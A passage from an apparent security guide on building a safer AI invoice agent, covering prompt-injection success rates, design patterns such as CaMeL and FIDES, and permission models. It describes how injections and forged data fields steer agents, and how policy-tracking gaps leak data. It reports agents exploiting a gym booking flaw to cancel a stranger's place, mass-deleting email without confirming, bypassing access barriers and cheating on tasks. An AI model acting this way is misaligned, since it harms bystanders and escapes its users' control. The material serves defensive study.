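Developers now publish such rates, and they have fallen quickly. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. The attacks come from the automated attacker described in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI also trains its models against this kind of attacker, so the results may overstate their resistance. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that the earlier Sol figures measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

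Gray Swan's benchmark provides an outside check, using attacks from public competitions to test coding, tool use and computer use. OpenAI reports that with safeguards on, at least one of 15 attempts against Astra succeeded in 8.5% of cases. For Claude Opus 5, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15.

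The two companies' results are not consistent enough to show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% in OpenAI's publication and 20.0% in Anthropic's on what looks like the same test, so the selection of attacks or the model's settings must have differed. OpenAI's attacks also dated from the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so nobody had designed them to defeat it. In that respect, Astra's 8.5% is more comparable to NIST's 11% than to its 81%.

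An agent's risk depends at least as much on what it does as on which model it uses. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Against an agent that operated a graphical screen, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. VentureBeat also reports that safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Anthropic's browser agent with Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. A company that builds its own agent on the same model does not automatically get those safeguards.

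The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, again in Anthropic's own software. If each scenario counts as one trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is about 2.3%.

Independent figures vary much more widely. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results that Gray Swan says it funds and controls itself. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model that companies can download and run themselves. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

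| Model | Test conditions | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker, indirect injection, average per query | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, safeguards on, within 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
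| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's independent tracker, within 15 attacks | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's independent tracker, within 15 attacks | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The security vendor PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, against which attacks succeeded only 2.5% of the time in Gray Swan's tracker. Its *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in alarming results, but its claim is consistent with what NIST found when it switched to new attacks.

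None of these tests involved supplier emails, an order database or notes that build up over months. The published rates can rule out a model that fails most of the time, but the company has to measure p for its own agent.

### Failures without an attacker

Injection rates do not cover cases in which nobody attacks the agent. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird describes having an agent book popular gym classes for him. The agent discovered that the booking software did not properly check members' permissions, and the agent could book classes months before they opened to members.

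Bird, who was fourth on a waiting list, then asked the agent about moving up. The agent found that it could cancel other people's reservations, tried this on the person in first place, and reported that Bird was now third. When he told it to undo the change, it replied that it could not add the person back, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. The story reached the news in August 2026, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the event to 30 April and identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

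Accounts differ on what Bird asked for. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up the list. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes a press account in which he only asked whether that was possible, and the agent removed the stranger while testing what it could do. If the second account is right, the agent took an irreversible action that Bird had not requested.

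In its response the day after the first news report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) connected the incident with specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted. Similarly, if a clerk asked the invoice agent whether an overdue payment could go out sooner, the agent might delete all the other proposals in the queue if the payment system let it.

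Telling an agent to be careful helps, but not reliably. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, had told her agent to confirm before acting, but it began mass-deleting her email and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

OpenAI has measured the effect of a written policy on when to ask for approval, using simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Without the policy, the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 6.8%. With the policy, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. OpenAI made these tests difficult on purpose, so the rates do not describe ordinary office work, but 4.3% is still high enough to concern a company whose agent proposes payments.

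Another OpenAI test is closer to the gym case. The model runs into a barrier it should respect, such as a message denying it access. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the outer controls that might have stopped the model.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. iAfrica reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Different models lead this ranking and the injection ranking, so a company choosing a model should look at both.

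### Ranked first, but seldom recorded

In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, which is separate from its list for agents. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third edition in a row. However, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone.

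OWASP says few clean cases reach a public database because teams fight injection hard. That is plausible, but the count would be just as low if practitioners were overrating the threat. Cases may also be undercounted because a company may not recognise an injection when it happens. The hypothetical bank account attack, for example, would look like ordinary invoice fraud or a clerk's mistake. However, the best-known injection cases are demonstrations by researchers, and these may have made the danger seem greater than its frequency warrants.

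Laboratory tests estimate how often an attack succeeds once someone tries it. Incident records combine how often people try, how often they succeed and how often anyone notices, without separating the three. How often criminals try is therefore the least certain number in the owner's estimate, and the company can improve it only by counting the suspicious emails in its own mailbox.

Incident records suggest that the owner should not spend the whole budget on defending against attackers. Practitioners rank misinformation only seventh, but it is among the top risks by recorded incidents. It covers false or incomplete output that misleads a person or a later step. Excessive agency, which covers agents with too many functions, permissions or freedoms, rose from sixth place to third. This category includes harm from ambiguous as well as manipulated output, so Bird's gym agent belongs there.

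### Staff and ordinary software fail too

Someone could object that this standard is unfair because clerks also pay false invoices and conventional programs also have bugs. In the gym incident, the harm was possible because the booking software, a conventional program, lacked a check.

The objection is right that an agent does not have to be perfect to be worth using, and that the company should compare the agent's expected loss with that of the clerks or program it would replace. Bird still thinks the permissions he gave his agent are worth granting. Accounts departments already have safeguards against human error, such as second signatures and payment limits, and most of these work just as well when an agent makes the mistake.

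But an agent fails differently from a clerk or a conventional program. A clerk who receives fifteen odd emails about the same bank account will probably become suspicious by the third. An agent that starts a fresh run for each email treats each one as the first, unless its notes or ordinary code keep count. Clerks also differ in what fools them, while every run of the agent uses the same model. A bug in a conventional program is usually repeatable, so a programmer can fix it and confirm the fix with one test. Confirming a fix to an agent takes hundreds of trials, and the result may not hold after the next model update.

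Agents also find flaws that people would not have looked for. Many members had presumably used that gym's booking page without learning that they could cancel one another's places. ASD advises organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses "at speed and scale". The company should expect its own agent to do the same in its internal systems, some of which may rely on staff never trying certain things.

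### Expected loss for the invoice agent

The expected annual loss from a path is the number of times it occurs in a year, multiplied by the chance that it leads to harm and by the cost of that harm. The figures below are hypothetical.

Suppose 20 attackers a year try to redirect a supplier's payments, each sending a batch of emails. In 2% of these attempts, a false account number reaches a payment proposal, and the clerk approves half of those proposals. Each success costs €40,000 before anyone notices. The expected loss is 20 × 0.02 × 0.5 × €40,000 = €8,000 a year.

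The 2% is the least reliable number here. It might be reasonable for attackers who reuse known injections but far too low for one who studies the agent, so the owner should repeat the calculation with a pessimistic value such as 40%. The table does this for two possible controls: a better filter that halves the attacker's chance of success, and a rule in ordinary code that limits the total paid to any newly recorded account to €2,000 until someone has phoned the supplier.

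| Control | Expected yearly loss at 2% | Expected yearly loss at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | €8,000 | €160,000 |
| Filter that halves the attacker's chance | €4,000 | €80,000 |
| €2,000 limit on new accounts | €400 | €8,000 |

The filter makes harm less likely, but its value depends on an estimate that a new attack could prove wrong. The limit caps the damage, so even if the owner was wrong about the attackers by a factor of twenty, the company would lose no more than it had expected to lose with no control. However, the limit makes suppliers who really have changed banks wait longer for their money.

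Better models, injection filters, restrictions on who can email the agent and approval by a clerk lower the probability of a harmful action. Payment limits, restrictions on which records a run can read and ways to reverse an action limit the damage. OWASP's advice on injection, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, favours this second group. OWASP recommends designing the system on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and constraining what the model may do and what its output can reach.

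The estimate needs a separate line for mistakes that no attacker caused. At 300 proposals a day and 250 working days, the agent makes 75,000 proposals a year. If 0.1% are wrong, the clerk misses one in five of those, and each miss costs the company €500 that it cannot recover, the yearly loss is 75,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 × €500 = €7,500. But 300 clean trials before launch would not rule out a failure rate of almost 1%, which would raise the yearly loss to almost €75,000. The company could pay for a larger test, or it could have ordinary code compare each proposed amount with the order, which would catch many of the errors whatever their true rate.

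The expected loss also doesn't show how much the company could lose in a bad year. In the first scenario, each of the 20 attackers has a 1% chance of getting money out, so the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The company will probably lose nothing that year, but if an attack succeeds, it will lose at least €40,000, five times the expected loss. The owner should therefore write down the largest plausible loss beside the expected loss for each path on the map, and start with the paths where a single successful attack would cost more than the company could afford.

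## Choosing how much freedom to give the agent and how to structure it

Some paths on the map lead to a loss that the company could not accept even once. The surest way to close such a path is to build the agent so that it cannot follow that path, whatever the model outputs. Every such restriction also blocks some legitimate work, so the owner has to know what each design prevents and which legitimate work it blocks.

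### Whether the job needs an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to consider every kind of solution for a repetitive task, including dropping a process that adds little value, because some may carry less risk than an agent. One alternative is a fixed workflow, in which a programmer decides the steps in advance.

For almost every ordinary invoice, the agent would take the same steps as in the hypothetical run from the first section, so a programmer could code that sequence in advance. The hard part is finding the amount in an attachment whose layout nobody foresaw. A conventional program can use a model for that one step, sending it the text and getting back a few values. This program is not an agent, because the model never chooses an action.

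A fixed workflow fails when a case doesn't fit the plan, such as a credit note that covers parts of three deliveries. The owner can sort a week's mail to find out how common such cases are. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 daily emails are ordinary invoices, questions about payment dates, or advertising, and the other 200 need someone to work out what to do. Then at most a tenth of the mail needs an agent.

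### Two rules of thumb

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can write text that makes such an agent fetch the data and pass it on. Loading an image or showing a link that a user might click counts as a way to send information out.

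The invoice agent has all three, since it sees every supplier's prices, reads mail from strangers and writes replies. It needs the emails and the orders to do its job, so its replies are the easiest capability to restrict. Willison distrusts products that claim to filter out injections, and calls a 95% detection rate "very much a failing grade". If each hostile email had an independent 5% chance of getting past such a filter, an attacker who sent 14 would have a better than even chance of getting at least one through.

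But the trifecta concerns only data theft. An agent with no mail tool or internet access would pass Willison's test but could still propose a payment to a criminal's account.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case by widening the third capability. It allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session (a run that starts with a fresh context): (A) processing untrustworthy inputs, (B) having access to sensitive systems or private data, and (C) changing state or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must validate the agent's actions.

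The company could remove A by accepting mail only from trusted senders, but it would lose new suppliers. Without B, the agent couldn't match invoices to orders. That leaves restricting C by having a person approve the agent's actions. A clerk already approves payments, but nobody approves the replies or the notes. If 1,000 emails a day need a reply, checking each reply for 30 seconds would take a clerk more than eight hours.

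Splitting the work into sessions is unsafe if the notes carry text between them. One session could read emails and write notes, with no access to orders or payments (A and C). Another could read notes and orders and propose payments, without seeing any email (B and C). Each session has only two properties, but a false bank account in an email would still reach the payment through the notes. Meta allows an agent to switch between permitted pairs, provided that the switch breaks the attacker's path from A through B to C. The owner therefore has to track the text across sessions and treat the notes as untrustworthy input.

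Meta acknowledges that the rule also doesn't cover mistakes, excessive privileges or a user who confirms a warning without reading it. It would not have helped with Bird's gym agent, because nobody had attacked it.

### Six patterns that limit what hostile text can do

Both rules show that a design is dangerous but give little guidance on how to build a better one. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models. Each of their six patterns comes closer to it by limiting the tasks the agent can do.

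In the **action-selector** pattern, the model turns a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the result. A customer service chatbot, for example, might fetch a link to the user's last order or refer the user to the password settings. Hostile text in the order data can't influence the model because the model never receives it. But the agent also can't react to results or take actions that aren't on the list.

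**Plan-then-execute** gives the agent more freedom. The model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted content, and then has to follow the list. When a user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, the model plans one call to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, though it can change the body of the email. The agent also can't adapt its plan to what it reads in the calendar, even when there is a good reason to.

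**Map-reduce** suits large numbers of documents. A separate model call, without harmful tools, examines each document and returns a narrow answer, and a later step combines the answers. In the paper's example, an agent searches files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. Each isolated call answers only whether its file is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file included, as they could by supplying a real invoice, but that file cannot affect the others. The pattern misses discrepancies between documents if the narrow answers don't reveal them.

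The **dual-LLM** pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, generalises this separation. It uses a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, and the privileged model can pass the variable to a tool by name without reading its contents. This keeps injections away from the privileged model, but it also keeps out legitimate information that should have changed the plan.

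**Code-then-execute** extends the same idea by having the model write a complete program before any untrusted text arrives. A program can contain conditions and loops, so it handles more complicated tasks than a list of calls. The model still has to foresee every case the program will meet, and an injection can still change the content the program processes.

**Context minimisation** deals mainly with hostile text in the user's own request. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for a car quote and adds text meant to get a large discount. The agent turns the request into a database query, and ordinary code deletes the request from the context before the model writes its answer. The deleted text can't influence the answer, but the model also can't address any detail that the query left out.

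No pattern suits every job. Across ten case studies, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues match an email and calendar assistant with plan-then-execute, dual-LLM and code-then-execute, but a software engineering agent only with dual-LLM. Several patterns also let an attacker change the contents of a permitted action, such as the account number in a planned payment. Preventing this requires tracking where each value came from, which CaMeL and FIDES do in different ways.

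### CaMeL: fixing the plan before the agent reads the email

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of that work, CaMeL combines the dual-LLM pattern with older security techniques for tracking information. Suppose a clerk asks a CaMeL agent to propose paying a supplier's latest invoice if the invoice matches its order.

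1. The privileged model reads the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, but no email. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that sets out which tools to call and under what conditions.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from the email, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns structured values such as an order number and an amount.
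4. The interpreter stores each value with tags, known as capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it. Values computed from it inherit those tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy compares the tags on the arguments with the rules for that tool, and allows or refuses the call.

A hostile sentence about a new bank account now reaches only the quarantined model. It can't cause a note to be written, because the program doesn't call the memory tool. It can still change the values that the quarantined model returns and influence which of the planned branches the program takes, for instance by making an amount fail to match. As *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains, separating the two models protects the sequence of actions but not necessarily the data. If the program takes the account number from the email, only the policy in step 5 can stop the payment.

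The tracking in step 4 has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows how a program can change a public variable when a bank balance is low and leave it alone when the balance is high. CaMeL updates the variable's tag only when the program changes the variable. The unchanged variable therefore reveals that the balance is high but has no tag to stop the agent from emailing it. CaMeL also runs in a loop that retries after a refusal. Each refusal reveals one yes-or-no fact about the protected data, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing the restricted Python with a language designed for security, because features inherited from Python make programs hard to analyse before they run.

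### FIDES: labels that restrict what the agent may do next

Microsoft's design, FIDES, keeps the ordinary agent loop, so the model still chooses its calls one at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, or more precisely who could have written it. The confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines data x with data y, the labels follow two rules:

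writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The rule for writers automatically adds everyone who could have influenced a source, as the owner did by hand when mapping the agent. The rule for readers keeps one supplier's information from reaching another. If staff and supplier A may read one order, and staff and supplier B may read another, only staff may read a text that draws on both. Emailing that text to supplier A would break the policy.

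The model's context has a label too. If a stranger's email entered the context, the whole context would become untrusted, and the agent could no longer take consequential actions in that run. FIDES avoids this by storing the email's text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. Unlike a strict dual-LLM design, it hides only data that would make the context's label more restrictive, so the model can still read trusted results.

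The model gets information about the hidden text by sending a question to a quarantined model, and it can limit the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight options carries three. Free text can carry any amount of information and can contain another injection. A policy can therefore let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted email but stop it from acting on a free-text answer.

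Ordinary code checks the policy before each tool call. A strict policy permits a consequential call only if everything that influenced it is trusted. A looser policy might require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message body, which would let the agent send a colleague a summary of web pages.

This adds work to each task. An ordinary agent makes two tool calls to read three emails and create any meeting they request. FIDES makes five: it reads the emails, checks whether they contain a request, reveals the yes-or-no answer, extracts the details and creates the event. Two of these calls run the quarantined model, so the company pays for extra model use and waits longer for the result.

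### What the protection costs in completed tasks

Researchers often compare such designs on AgentDojo, the framework NIST used in its hijacking experiments. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. The benchmark hides hostile text where untrusted data would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that ordinary code then checks the simulated environment, for instance to see whether money moved, so no model has to judge the outcome. The benchmark measures the attack success rate and the utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes.

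Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on it with GPT-4o, an older model. The table shows successful injections after the researchers removed misjudged cases by hand. The utility figures were measured without an attack and are simple averages over the four environments.

| Design | Successful injections | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 42% |
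| FIDES without policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

The policies stopped the attacks in both designs. FIDES recovered 8 percentage points of the utility that an ordinary agent lost under the policies, but its task completion rate was still 34 points below that of an agent with no protection. A better model narrowed the gap. With o1, which is trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The paper's introduction gives the utility loss from hiding data as only 6.3%, but its detailed results for GPT-4o show a loss of 23.7 points even without policies.

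The policy caused many of the banking failures by design. The tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file made the context untrusted, so the policy blocked the transaction. The invoice agent has the same problem, because an invoice is untrusted text that is supposed to lead to a payment. In AgentDojo, the right sequence of calls depended on the content the agent read in 44% of banking tasks but only 5% of office tasks. Designs that restrict the planner are therefore likely to hurt payment work more than office work.

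CaMeL similarly reduces how many tasks agents complete. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested it on three of AgentDojo's environments. With GPT-5.4-mini, CaMeL reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 6.9% to 1.8%, but completed tasks fell from 77.2% to 52.6%. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, successful attacks fell from 58.6% to zero and completed tasks from 66.7% to 26.3%. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

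A company could buy a more resistant model and keep most of its automation, which may be enough when one successful attack would do little damage. In the same *AutoDojo* tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence completed 70.2% of tasks, and attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time, or 1.8% when the benchmark generated its own attacks. Relying on the model's resistance is harder to justify for a payment path, because NIST found that new attacks can succeed far more often than known ones against the same model. A rule that never lets an emailed account number reach the payment tool works the same way against an attack that nobody has seen before.

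The rule has to be correct, though. A later design in *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) kept the attack success rate at zero in all four environments against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence. However, the experiment supplied the correct ("oracle") policy for each task, whereas a company has to write its own. A partial copy of CaMeL may not help either. In *INFUSE* (2026), a simplified control modelled on CaMeL checked agents' shell commands but barely changed the attack success rate across five models. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptation, but it is a reason to doubt that a home-made version would match CaMeL's published results.

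AgentDojo may also understate the loss of usefulness. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks and helpful instructions from third parties. Real suppliers send such instructions, for example when they ask the company to quote a new reference number. An agent that can't act on outside instructions will fail at some of this work.

### Splitting the work among several agents

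Protecting each agent does not guarantee that the whole system is protected. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with a system in which a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent each ran CaMeL. They planted a hostile instruction in the database, then asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack.

The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans. The coordinator then put the summary, including the hostile text, into its message to the notification agent. The data lost its untrusted status at this point, because the notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request. Its planner therefore read the hostile text as trusted and added a step to email an outside address.

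The researchers' solution is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that the receiving planner sees only the instructions. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, without additional policies, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, but the drop was smaller for more capable models. A model that reads emails for the invoice agent should therefore never pass its findings to a payment agent in free text.

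### Attacks that contain no instruction

Much of this protection aims to stop the model from following hostile instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies text that imitates trusted data instead of giving instructions. When a tool returns an email, the mail system supplies the sender field, and whoever wrote the email supplies the body. A model judges where each field ends by what looks likely, whereas a conventional parser determines it exactly. A body that even roughly resembles the tool's own format can therefore make the model see a second email from a trusted sender.

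The researchers demonstrated the attack on real products. Text in a product review made browser agents press the wrong button, which could have been "Buy Now". A GitHub comment made coding agents treat a command as the project maintainer's recommendation. These agents asked the user for confirmation first, but they based their explanation on the same forged data, so the request looked reasonable.

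The researchers then ran 108 data injections and 935 ordinary instruction injections on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2. Without added defences, the instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and the data injections 49.1%. A classifier that screens inputs detected none of the data injections. A plan-then-execute design reduced their success rate only to 40.7%, because they change the data the plan uses and not the plan itself. CaMeL without policies reduced it to 25.0%. The table shows the defences for which the researchers report both security and utility.

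| Defence | Data injections that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes added to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which checks tool calls against policies | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL Strict, with policies and full tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

CaMeL's normal setting, which also has policies, allowed 23.1% of the attacks. Choi and colleagues traced this to a programming error that dropped the tags when the quarantined model extracted a value. This flaw was in the code, not the design, so an owner has to test the tags as well as the policies.

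Ordinary false data, such as the polite email about a new bank account, can succeed without imitating anything. Tracking where data came from still helps, because a policy can refuse any account number that came from an email.

Tracking untrusted values isn't enough when the task needs one of them. The amount on an invoice comes from the supplier, so the system will always tag it as untrusted. Blocking every untrusted amount would stop all invoices, while accepting them would let false amounts through. The company can find the false ones only by comparing the amount with information the supplier doesn't control, such as the order and the warehouse's delivery record.

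### Which tasks an agent should have

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. They point to gaps in security tools, immature standards, and governance rules designed for human employees. Read literally, this advice rules out the invoice agent, because proposing payments based on confidential prices and bank details is both risky and sensitive.

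Other sources would allow more if the structure limits the harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to recruitment and medical chatbots as well as to booking trips. Costa and colleagues argue that banking and medical uses need guarantees that don't depend on the model's judgement, which assumes that agents will be used there. Meta describes a coding agent that can change production systems as long as it reads only data from trusted authors. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) assumes that agents are moving into complex roles across business systems, and asks security teams to keep the agents' tasks within permitted bounds.

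Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI develop agents, so they gain from wider use. The agencies lose nothing when a company gives up useful automation. The disagreement is mainly about whether risk belongs to a whole task or to the individual decisions within it. For example, letting an agent pay an invoice is risky, but letting it read the order number is not, if ordinary code decides what happens next.

The experiments support wider use only when a policy specifies exactly which values can reach which tool and the tracking behind it works. Attack success fell to zero under those conditions, but stayed well above 20% in the data-injection tests when policies were incomplete or tags were missing. The agencies' advice is therefore a sensible default for an agent that chooses its own steps, but too strict for a system in which the model only fills in a few values that code can check. For each part of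 the job, the owner can check whether anyone can write such an exact policy, and keep a person in charge where no one can.

### The invoice agent redesigned

The hypothetical company decides to let ordinary code handle the 1,800 routine emails. A quarantined model with no tools reads each one and returns a category from a fixed list, an order number, an invoice number and an amount. The code takes the sender's address from the mail system, so text in the email body can't forge it. It then checks that the order exists and belongs to the supplier registered under that address.

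If the amount matches the order and the warehouse has recorded the delivery, the code proposes the payment. It takes the account number from a register that only the accounts department can edit, and builds the payment reference from the order number. Since no text from the email appears on the clerk's screen, the page can't load an image that an attacker put in the email.

| Part of the job | Who or what decides the next step | What can pass from the email | Worst likely result of a hostile email |
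|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting the mail | Code | One category from a fixed list | The email lands in the wrong queue |
| Proposing payments | Code, then a clerk | Order number, invoice number and amount | The right supplier gets a payment too early or twice |
| Answering questions about payment | A model that picks one of eight standard replies | The choice of reply | The supplier's registered address gets the wrong reply |
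| Changing bank details | Accounts staff, after phoning the supplier | Nothing, except an alert | Staff make an unnecessary call |
| Handling the 200 unusual emails | An agent, with a clerk approving every draft | Free text | The clerk approves a misleading draft |

Code now records dates, amounts and the email each entry came from, replacing the old agent's free-text notes. This also makes a false entry easier to trace. A second check compares invoice numbers with earlier payments to catch duplicates.

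Only the last row still contains an agent in the full sense. In each run, the agent can read one supplier's email and that supplier's records, but it can't send anything, write records or propose payments. In Meta's terms, it has properties A and B, and the clerk controls C. If the clerk decides that an unusual invoice is payable, they enter the order number in the payment system by hand, so the agent's text never becomes an instruction to another program. Checking 200 drafts a day at two minutes each takes almost seven hours. Letting the agent send its own replies would save that time, but the company would have to accept the risk that a supplier's email could steer what the agent writes to that supplier.

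The new design sends some legitimate mail to a clerk, such as an invoice that covers three orders or leaves out the order number, even if the old agent would have handled it correctly. The owner can add a new planned route for any type of case that keeps recurring.

An email alone can no longer redirect a payment, so a determined attacker will probably turn to the register of bank accounts and the staff who edit it. The separation also depends on what each part of the system can log in to. If the program that reads the mail holds the same credentials as the one that proposes payments, a fault in the first could still give an attacker access to the second.

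## Giving the agent an identity and limited permissions

The owner now has to decide which account each program in the redesigned invoice system uses and what that account may do.

A credential, such as a password, key or certificate, proves an identity. Authentication checks that proof, and authorisation determines what the identity may do. After a login, many systems issue a token, which is a piece of data that a program attaches to its requests instead of a password. Tokens are usually digitally signed.

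### Whose rights the agent uses

An agent can act under its own account or with the rights of the person it serves. Its own account suits work that starts when nobody is present, such as processing an invoice that arrives overnight. Each action appears in the log under the agent's name, and an administrator can close the account without locking anyone out. But the agent has the same access whoever instructs it, so people can use it to do things their own rights don't allow. This is known as the confused deputy problem, and it is how an insider got the patching agent to delete firewall logs.

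An agent with a junior clerk's permissions can open only the records she can, but that includes records unrelated to its task. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem on supercomputers, where shared storage typically organises files by user. A researcher who works on three projects gives an agent access to all three data sets at once, and hostile text in one can make the agent access the others.

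The quickest way to give an agent someone's permissions is to share that person's login. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, describes this as a common pattern. The payment system then can't distinguish the agent from the clerk and logs the actions of both under the clerk's name. Running an agent under an employee's account on the employee's own computer has the same effect. NIST considers shared logins a particular problem for financial transactions because these need non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that whoever took an action can't later deny it.

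With delegated access, the agent keeps its own identity and borrows some of the user's rights for one task:

usable rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ rights the task needs

Suppose a clerk is allowed to read every supplier's orders, save drafts and release payments. The agent that drafts the clerk's replies to unusual emails is allowed only to read orders and save drafts. When its task concerns one supplier, it can read only that supplier's orders and save a draft. A hostile email can't make it release a payment, even though the clerk could. If the token identifies both the clerk and the agent, the log can also show that the agent acted and for whom.

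### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

The Five Eyes procurement scenario shows how an attacker can misuse an agent's own account. The left column below follows the Australian Signals Directorate's description of the scenario, and the right column adds the permission or record that would have changed each step.

| What happens | What would have changed it |
|---|---|
| To reduce friction, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts | The right to read contracts and propose payments, but not to change contracts or approve payments |
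| The company reviews these permissions only at launch | Permissions that lapse every three months unless the owner renews them |
| Other agents come to trust the agent's output | A rule that the agent's output never authorises another agent's action |
| An attacker compromises a minor tool and inherits the agent's access | A separate credential for the tool, valid only for the tool's own job |
| The attacker sends crafted requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments | A fresh check of every call, with approval reserved for a different identity |
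| The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work | A record of which person, tool or message led to each call |

The scenario doesn't specify how the attacker uses the tool to gain the agent's privileges. If the agent's program passes its own token to the tool, the attacker can copy the token and use it directly, which a separate credential for the tool prevents. If the tool only returns text, the attacker has to steer the model into misusing the agent's privileges, and a separate credential doesn't help because the agent makes the calls itself.

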